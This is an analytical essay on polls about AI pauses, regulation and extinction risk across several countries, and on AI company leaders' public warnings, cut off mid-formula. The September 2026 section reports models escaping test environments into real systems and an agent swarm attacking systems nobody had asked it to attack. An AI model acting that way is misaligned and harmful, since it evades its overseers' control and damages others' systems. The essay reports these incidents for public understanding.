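The way a question describes AI can affect the answer too. Monmouth found in early 2023 that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Elsey and Moss found 48% a few months later. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. Elsey and Moss also offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from, so the description was not the only difference.

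Answers to questions about bills depend even more on how the bill is described, because few respondents have heard of it. Often the pollster or the poll's sponsor already supports the bill or something like it. The AI Policy Institute described the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to respondents as "bipartisan", named a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, and said that the bill would override "restrictive" agreements that prevent employees from speaking out. Respondents read this favourable summary before the arguments for and against the bill. Support was 69%, with almost no difference between the parties.

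A summary can also hide details that people would disagree about. The institute found 71% support for a bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release, but the question left out whether anyone would check the results and what would happen to a model that failed. The Sanders–Casar bill is even harder to summarise, since published accounts differ on what it would count as superintelligence.

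A different kind of survey, the conjoint experiment, could show which details matter. Respondents compare proposals with several features, and researchers vary those features to estimate the effect of each. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this method for AI regulation. Its respondents compare two proposals that can differ in purpose, in whether governments or technology firms develop them, and in whether they apply nationally or internationally. A similar experiment on a pause could vary its length, its penalties and the condition for ending it.

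### Who paid for the poll

Several of these polls come from groups that want action on AI, including the Future of Life Institute. AI Impacts calls the AI Policy Institute a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and adds that Public First, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may have agendas too. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network cited "our polling" when he called for AI legislation "now".

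To check a sponsored poll, a reader needs the full questionnaire, which shows what respondents read before the important question and whether both sides had comparable arguments. The AI Policy Institute publishes its questionnaire, which does not entirely match its report. The report says that the central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the three questions that compare standards, a pause and no regulation include no arguments against any of them, so standards appear to have no drawbacks.

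Before those questions, respondents had also read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and had judged a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI. This probably made the option of no regulation less attractive, but it is harder to guess how it affected the choice between standards and a pause.

The Future of Life Institute's February poll had a similar weakness. Before asking about superintelligence, it gave respondents six pairs of statements, each with one cautious statement and one that favoured fast progress. In the first pair, the cautious statement also said that companies should be honest about what their AI can do. Hardly anyone would disagree with that part, so it may be why some people chose the statement.

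Even so, polls sponsored by advocacy groups do not show more support for caution than other polls when the questions are similar. Among people who chose between caution and speed, the two advocacy groups found 70% and 78% for caution, while the two news organisations found 77% and 81%. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute found 49% support for an enforced pause, less than the 57% that YouGov found with its plainest question. When respondents could choose a milder option, Quinnipiac found 30% support for a halt and the AI Policy Institute found 21%. These comparisons are loose and cover only a handful of polls, but none suggests that sponsors inflated support.

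Sponsors influence which questions get asked. The Future of Life Institute and Data for Progress asked whether people support a halt, and found more support than Politico and Quinnipiac, which asked people to choose between a halt and an alternative.

The question also affects how united the parties look. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", and it found that 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. In May 2026 Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. About six in ten Democrats chose to coordinate, and about six in ten Republicans chose to act independently.

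## What do people outside the United States want?

People in many other countries also care more about developing AI safely than quickly, but polls about halting its development are much harder to find there than in the United States. The most direct are from Britain, where 60% of adults supported prohibiting smarter-than-human AI in January 2025, and China, where 27% supported a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Most other surveys cover only regulation or general concern.

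### Britain

YouGov conducted the January 2025 poll for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the most capable AI, and surveyed 2,344 adults online over two days. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports majority support for every measure it lists:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute | 82% |
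| Legal accountability for companies whose AI causes harm | 82% |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
| Prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| Making the AI Safety Institute a regulator | 74% |
| A licensing regime | 71% |
| Prohibiting AI that could recursively improve itself | 63% |
| Prohibiting smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

The technology site BGR described the 87% as support for a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release. Such a law would be a mandatory standard, not a pause. At least 27% of respondents supported it but did not support a prohibition on smarter-than-human AI.

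The ban on smarter-than-human AI had the least support of anything on the list, although Perrigo's *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (2025), which first reported the poll in TIME, led with it. More people supported banning a specific danger, such as AI escaping from the computers where its developers confine it. A system much smarter than people might well be able to escape too, so respondents may have reacted to how threatening each description sounded.

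ControlAI also reports that 73% favour "halting the quick development of superintelligence". This wording could mean stopping development or only slowing it, so the figure is not good evidence of support for either.

A newer study, *UK Compass* by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, used YouGov to survey 2,911 adults in December 2025. It found that 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. When respondents had to choose, 85% said Britain needs stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. Only 18% had any trust in the government's ability to control AI, which means that many supporters of stronger laws doubt the government can do so.

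*UK Compass* describes its 85% as the latest figure in a trend that has been rising for years. Only two of the figures in that trend come from the same series, a tracking survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which support for AI regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024/25. The others come from surveys that asked different questions. In late 2025, for example, 89% said that safety should take priority over speed, even if development slows. So the 10-point rise in the tracking survey is better evidence of a trend than the jump to 85% or 89%.

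Elena Simperl, an AI researcher at King's College London, concluded that the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better, as Greenberg reported in *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*. She based this on the college's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), for which the research took place in April 2026. Her conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 65% who think AI is moving too fast. It fits better with the 89%, because people who would accept a delay if safety required it may not want one for its own sake.

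Official surveys give less guidance on policy, and two from Britain do not show whether people would support a pause. In June 2026, the ONS, the national statistics agency, asked whether people expected AI to benefit them, and 47% of those aged 16 to 29 agreed, compared with 16% of those aged 70 and over. DSIT, the government department responsible for technology, measured awareness and use of AI in its 2025/26 survey.

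In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. That summer, it asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 13% picked robots or AI, slightly fewer than picked the death of the world's bees. Most people can evidently be concerned about AI without ranking it among the greatest dangers. Neither question asked what governments should do.

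### The European Union and Australia

*Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI*, by YouGov researchers English, Posthofen and colleagues, provides the best comparison between countries. In 2025, they used the same wording in every country to ask whether it was more important for governments to regulate AI effectively, even if this slows AI down, or for companies to develop AI freely, even with less regulation. A majority in every country surveyed chose regulation.

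| Country | Regulate | Develop freely | Regulate, among those who chose | General feeling about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 78% | 8% | 91% | Mostly negative |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | 88% | Slightly negative |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 82% | Positive |
| United States | 71% | 14% | 84% | Mostly negative |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 76% | Evenly split |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 73% | Positive |

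People in Spain and Romania felt the most positive about AI, but support for regulation differed by 18 points between the two countries. Leaving out undecided people removes about half of that gap. The broad AI law that the European Union passed in 2024 covers both Germany and Spain, so it doesn't by itself explain why support for new rules was much lower in Germany.

These results show that majorities in several EU countries would accept slower development, but not that they would support a halt. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* goes further and finds a demand for "rules, not bans" in a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the polling company Mandate. The article cites no question about a ban, so its conclusion about bans is the writer's interpretation. In the survey, 46% of Britons and 50% of Americans said AI's effects on society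 were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know what to think of AI's merits, so a well-publicised argument for or against a ban could still change opinion considerably.

In an Australian poll, as in the American ones, people's answers depended on the alternatives offered. The most popular option in the Safe AI Campaign's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) was balanced regulation that keeps people safe while allowing innovation. When respondents had to choose between minimal and strict rules, 69% chose strict ones. The campaign interprets the rise in that figure since its previous survey as a sign that people are losing patience.

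### Does optimism about AI reduce support for regulation?

Polls in China suggest that people can trust AI and still want it regulated. A 2025 poll by the communications firm Edelman found that 87% of people in China trusted AI, the highest share of any country polled, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States, according to *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025). The next month, researchers asked more than 14,000 people in seven countries whether AI requires regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports that agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, at about the same level in all three.

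India is an exception to that pattern. Dreksler and colleagues found that people there were also more optimistic about AI than people in the West, but that support for regulation was lowest in India and South Africa among the seven countries. Support was still substantial in both.

People can want regulation without wanting it to put safety first. The researchers tested this in the seven-country survey with a conjoint experiment, which asked respondents to choose between pairs of proposals for AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed either to make people safer or to promote innovation. Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. These figures understate the preference for safety because the two proposals in a pair often had the same aim. When the aims differed, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of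 the time.

This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so although Chinese respondents strongly supported regulation, they did not clearly prefer regulation that favours safety over innovation. Some of them may have wanted rules that help the industry grow.

Within countries, people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of regulation and more likely to put safety first. But more optimistic groups can support regulation almost as much. In the *UK Compass* survey, people from ethnic minorities were more likely than white British people to be excited about AI (30% versus 17%), but only slightly less likely to want strong regulation (79% versus 86%). Optimism and support for regulation can even rise together. The share of Britons who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose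 by five points between 2022 and 2025, according to Ipsos data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, while support for regulation was also growing.

Optimism about AI may matter more to whether people support a pause. The Jamestown Foundation's 2024 *Survey* of students at elite Chinese universities found less support for pausing AI development than the 51% to 61% that Rethink Priorities and YouGov had found among Americans. Among the students, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, though 85% supported government regulation. The *Survey* also cites a poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, about the 2023 open letter. In that poll, 27.4% of Chinese respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, about half the American level.

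Two polls are weak evidence of opinion in a country of 1.4 billion people, especially when one covered only elite students and both predate the most capable systems of 2026. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* suggests another reason for caution. Many people in China lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and some may embrace AI because they fear being left behind, which a poll would record as optimism.

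### What if other countries paused too?

A common objection to a national pause is that rival countries could keep building the same systems, so it matters whether other countries would join. The country that paused would lose its lead and might face much the same danger from AI it doesn't control. AI companies use this argument to explain why they keep developing AI. BGR raised it against the British poll, calling a ban on smarter-than-human AI futile if the rest of the world develops it anyway. The objection is especially strong for Britain because most leading developers are American or Chinese, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

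A pause that takes effect only if rivals also stop would largely answer this objection, provided each country could check that the others were complying. Many people might prefer a joint pause to a race, but prefer a race to pausing alone. They would support a treaty but oppose a national pause, so a poll that asked only about a national pause would count them as opponents of any pause. A question that does not say who would stop may overstate support, because people may assume that everyone would.

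*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that rival countries could agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Winning the race is worth much less to a government that thinks nobody could control superintelligence, so stopping together becomes more attractive. The paper cites rising public concern as one sign that governments may come to see the danger this way, but acknowledges that concern does not necessarily change policy. Its polling evidence includes surveys of Americans by YouGov and Reuters/Ipsos. A moratorium would also depend on China, where the public is much less worried.

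The polls closest to this subject ask about rivalry or cooperation in general, not about a pause that depends on other countries. When a 2024 British survey by Dupont, Baron and colleagues raised the possibility of China taking the lead, 43% chose responsible development and 39% chose staying at the frontier. YouGov's later British poll found a much wider margin in favor of regulation, 78% to 8%. The questions differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the prospect of losing to China weakens support for caution.

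In the 2024 *Survey*, 60.7% of Chinese students believed that AI will not be developed safely unless China and the United States work together, while about a quarter thought it would be safe regardless. Gallup found that 42% of Americans wanted their country to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies and 14% independently. A coalition of allies could still race against China, so wanting one is not the same as supporting a treaty between rivals.

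The seven-country experiment also compared national with international regulation. People in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, although these are the two countries whose agreement matters most for a joint pause. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, where one country's decisions most obviously endanger others, and people might see superintelligence the same way.

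*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) included a question closer to a worldwide halt. Respondents rated their agreement with a global ban on data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human AI. The study averaged these ratings with those for two other bans, on smarter-than-human AI and on sentient AI, so its combined score does not show how many people supported the data center ban.

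## How many people fear extinction from AI, and how much does it matter to them?

About three-quarters of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and roughly a quarter think it likely that AI will cause human extinction. Only about one in twenty name AI among their top two political issues. Headlines often merge these findings, but concern, perceived likelihood and political priority are different things. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, as they are when they buy fire insurance. They can also expect a disaster some day but vote on more immediate issues, such as the price of groceries.

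*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, a political magazine. The survey, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, measured both how likely voters think extinction from AI is and how much of a priority it is to them. The polling firm Echelon Insights also measured priority for its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), asking 1,012 likely voters to pick the country's biggest and second-biggest issues from a list of 16.

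| What it measures | Poll | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Concern | YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 14% very, 26% somewhat |
| Likelihood | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
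| Likelihood | The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Likelihood compared with other causes | YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three most likely causes of human extinction | 16% chose robots or AI |
| Priority | The Argument, May–June 2026 | Top two issues | 6% named AI |
| Priority | Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country | 1% AI first, 3% AI second |

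### Concern

The two questions about concern produced very different totals, 73% for Quinnipiac and 41% for YouGov. YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, which should have raised its figure, because nuclear weapons are a technology too. But it asked about something that *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about something that *could* threaten it, and more people will worry about a possible threat than about a prediction of extinction.

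Undecided people account for some of the gap. About 14% of YouGov's respondents were neither concerned nor unconcerned, compared with 2% of Quinnipiac's. Among those who gave an opinion, 48% were concerned in YouGov's survey and 74% in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac also did its interviews half a year later than YouGov, just after a wave of public warnings from the AI industry.

Working in technology does not seem to make people much more or less afraid. In YouGov's survey, 43% of those who had worked in the industry were concerned about technology ending the human race, about the same share as among all adults. Another 51% were unconcerned, which was more than average because fewer of them were unsure.

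### Likelihood

The three answers in Politico's poll add up to 63%, which The Express Tribune reported as "about two-thirds". Rounding could have lowered that total by at most 1.5 points, so "more than six in ten" would have been more accurate.

The total also combines very different beliefs, since a "moderate" risk of destroying humanity might mean a 2% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another. The 37% who called the risk significant or almost certain are a better guide to how many people take extinction seriously. That share is close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac less than two weeks later that they were very concerned.

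In Politico's poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of extinction from AI. That 10-point partisan gap is slightly smaller than the 14-point gap on whether to pause development.

In August 2025, YouGov instead asked which causes were the *most likely* to lead to human extinction, so a person who thinks extinction almost impossible could still choose three. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and AI (16%). Another 3% chose a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion. Those two answers give a rough idea of how many people were joking or not paying attention, and far more people chose AI than either.

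The limit of three choices may have distorted the party results. Republicans (18%) were slightly more likely than Democrats (12%) to choose AI, although Democrats were the more concerned party in YouGov's 2026 survey. Climate change probably explains the difference, because 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on it and only 12% of Republicans did. The limit cannot fully explain why AI ranked fifth, because respondents made only about two choices each on average. Age made more difference than party, with 21% of adults under 30 choosing AI compared with 11% of those 65 and over.

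### Extinction and other worries about AI

People worry more about familiar harms than about extinction. The clearest evidence is YouGov's 2026 survey, which used the same scale for many effects of technology. In that survey, 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about personal privacy, twice the share who were concerned about the end of the human race. Children's development concerned 79%, and government surveillance 76%.

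The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a similar ranking of worries about AI in particular. Asked about the next ten years, 69% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. The survey had no question about extinction.

When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. People in either group could fear extinction, because a person could use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone. The result suggests that most people still associate AI danger with people who intend harm. The usual argument for a pause is about systems that nobody can control, which could be dangerous even if no person intended harm.

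Still, control of AI ranks high among the public's priorities for government action on the technology. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said this of protecting the workforce. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer than half to competing with China.

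Respondents rated each of these goals separately, however, so they could call all of them important without having to choose among them. "Human control" is also a mild phrase that covers much more than preventing extinction. Someone who wants a person to approve AI's medical decisions might have no fear that AI will kill everyone.

### Why so few people treat it as a priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but most of them (25% of all voters) did not name AI as one of their top two issues. About one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else.

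These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded, but among voters who thought extinction was likely, at least 89% left AI out of their top two. Expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to how people ranked AI. Most of the 6% who named AI probably had reasons other than extinction, such as jobs.

Other surveys from the same period agree that AI ranked low:

- In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1% of likely voters in closely contested districts said AI was the most important issue for Congress.
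- Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) let people answer in their own words. AI did not get a category of its own in the results, although climate did with 1%.
- Only 6% of the senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, and 93% expected inflation to be.

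Jain's title says that the 25% "don't care", which goes too far because these results don't distinguish a voter who would have put AI third from one who never thinks about it.

In YouGov's 2025 survey, 16% chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, while 4% of Echelon Insights' respondents named it as one of the two biggest issues. Climate change was chosen by 34% in the YouGov survey, but only 6% of Echelon Insights' respondents named the environment and climate change. Nuclear war was the most common answer on extinction, at 55%, and national security, the closest option on Echelon Insights' list, got 8%. The comparison is loose because the surveys were ten months apart and covered different populations, but it suggests that most people give a low rank to any catastrophe that seems remote, not just AI.

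Some people may say that extinction is likely without having thought about it before being asked. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 40% of respondents said they understood the issues around AI "not very much" or "not at all". Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives.

There is some evidence against this explanation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For how often they used AI, which they should know well, it was 0.66. So people's general outlook on AI is fairly stable. Their beliefs about extinction could be much less stable, and no survey described here asked the same people about extinction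 twice.

**Some respondents probably used words loosely.** Taken literally, Politico's result means that one adult in six is almost certain that AI will destroy humanity. Some of them probably meant they were almost certain of a risk, since the question was about what AI could do. "Likely" is vague too, and neither question, as reported, set a date. A voter who expects AI to wipe out humanity in 500 years has no reason to rank it above this year's rent. Pollsters could test this by asking for a percentage and a time frame, then checking whether people who give a high chance within, say, 20 years are more likely to call AI a top issue.

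People may also avoid thinking about the danger because they see no way to reduce it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill almost everyone, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One interview is very weak evidence, and polls about the country's biggest issue don't measure whether people think anyone can solve it.

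Powerlessness may better explain how people vote. A voter who fears AI needs a candidate or party that offers to do something about it. But few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, according to an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll. A New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans only a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

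The best-supported explanation is that people have more immediate worries. In Echelon Insights' poll, 46% of respondents named cost of living as one of their two biggest issues, more than ten times the share who named AI. Theusch's main concern about AI was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

So far, even the fear of losing jobs to AI is mostly about other people's jobs. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 22% of people in work were worried about their current job. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI, so opinion may harden as the technology reaches more workplaces. If it does, some worried people could choose "jobs and the economy" rather than AI in issue polls, which would keep the figure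 for AI low.

Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would make AI a priority. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how much damage the end of *Roe v. Wade* would do to Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. The comparison works for job losses or a large cyberattack, which could change how people vote at the next election. But nobody would be left to react to extinction, so voters would have to respond to a warning or a smaller disaster.

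### The November 2026 midterms

AI became more important to voters in the year before the midterms, but from a very low starting point. Echelon Insights' *October 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025) listed 15 issues as options, and AI was not one of them, though the firm had added it by June 2026. Blue Rose Research (2026), another polling firm, found early that year that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous 12 months, but it still ranked 29th out of 39.

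All the issue rankings above predate the warnings of September 2026, so they cannot show whether the warnings made AI more of a priority. Surveys closer to the election suggest that any rise was too small to put AI among the main issues. In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*). In October, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

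The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states on election day, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reported that about four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten said the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

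AI affected the 2026 elections through data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run it. Data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their community. This opposition helped Democrats, since most opponents voted for them. CBS News also found that in the Ohio Senate race, where data centers were a campaign issue, opponents of local construction backed the Democratic winner, Sherrod Brown.

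Opposition had grown quickly before the election. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area in June and July, up from 49% in February and March. Powerlessness may matter here too, because a town can refuse a data center but cannot stop a company from training a more capable model elsewhere.

However, votes against data centers are poor evidence that people fear extinction. In Echelon Insights' June survey, 78% believed that data centers strain the local power grid and 74% that they use too much water. The firm also found that 62% of voters opposed a data center for AI in their community, while 53% opposed one for services such as online search and video streaming. Most of the opposition would therefore exist without AI. The nine-point difference could reflect any concern about AI, from job losses to extinction.

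## What have AI companies told the public about extinction risk?

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all publicly acknowledged that AI could cause human extinction. They first did so together in May 2023, and several industry leaders have since given numerical estimates of the risk. The most explicit warnings came in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, and the bluntest of these were from employees speaking for themselves. The companies are more guarded in official documents, and few of their warnings include a commitment to act.

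### The Statement on AI Risk

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did more than 100 professors of AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists.

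The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a long letter. Altman had criticised the open letter calling for a pause two months earlier, but he signed this statement. Because it was so short, signatories did not have to say how likely extinction was, when it might happen or what they would do about it. A company head could sign it and keep training larger models without breaking any promise. Some journalists suspected that the statement was a publicity exercise, or an attempt to get rules that would suit the largest companies.

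### Probabilities

Company leaders have also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, often because an interviewer asked.

| Person | Estimate | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 5% to 50% | 2011 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Above zero, "worth researching really carefully" | February 2024 |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | Below 0.01% | April 2024 |
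| Benjamin Mann, co-founder of Anthropic | Up to 10% | July 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Above zero, "big enough to take seriously" | October 2025 |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Above 10% within a decade | September 2026 |

These figures are hard to compare because the people who gave them mean different things by catastrophe. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include a permanent dictatorship as well as everyone's death. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) gave Amodei's figure as 10% to 25% and described it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, a narrower outcome than Amodei described. Hubinger's estimate is the clearest because he specified both the event (AI killing all humans) and the period.

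The company leaders who give numbers are roughly in line with other experts, whose estimates vary widely. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would lead to extinction, or to a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 14.4%, because a minority gave very high figures.

### September 2026

The companies' warnings had already become more urgent that summer. The July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that AI might soon improve too fast for people to understand or control it, but did not mention extinction. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than first reported. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Both companies endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

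OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Pachocki then wrote that no lab had solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, September 6, 2026). Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

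Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said some people in the industry thought AI might threaten human life by the end of the decade, and insisted that his warning was not a "marketing stunt".

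According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not accuse them of faking it. He also thought that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such systems.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post from September 13, put the total at 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts about leaving OpenAI had received. The number of people was probably much lower, since one person can view a post several times. Even so, few statements about extinction from inside an AI company have probably had a larger audience.

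Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to". Stanciuc paraphrased this as an admission that the company was not on a path to finding a plan, which is somewhat stronger than what Hubinger wrote.

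Amodei did not contradict either of them. He said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. On September 12 he published an essay. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), citing The New York Times, gives its length as 3,800 words.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm could grow from there if AI became more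 powerful without adequate safeguards.

That scenario is more concrete than anything in the 2023 statement and much closer in time than most forecasts of extinction, but it is a smaller disaster. A reader who learned of the essay from a headline about rogue agents might think the danger is an extreme form of cybercrime.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
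2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law required it.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company is keeping its promises, but they do not slow development. Amodei wrote that "pacing" would not mean halting model training, so he was asking for a slowdown, not a pause.

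Other industry leaders soon agreed. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI rents data center capacity to Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. He added that the company did not have to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption to work on safety (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Hassabis had taken a related position before the essay. In July, Stephanie Chan, a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, named him among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down, which is a weaker position than wanting to slow down now.

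The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating economic power in Anthropic.

### Proposals for limits

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles that a law might include: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced development. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

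He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk can never be zero, but that the right choices could make it "very small". This can be consistent with his 25% estimate, since a person can think a danger is avoidable and still expect a one-in-four chance that people fail to avoid it. But the November essay alone gives a much more reassuring impression than the interview alone.

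OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal the same month. Pachocki had suggested industry-wide limits based on a measurement called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on November 23. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

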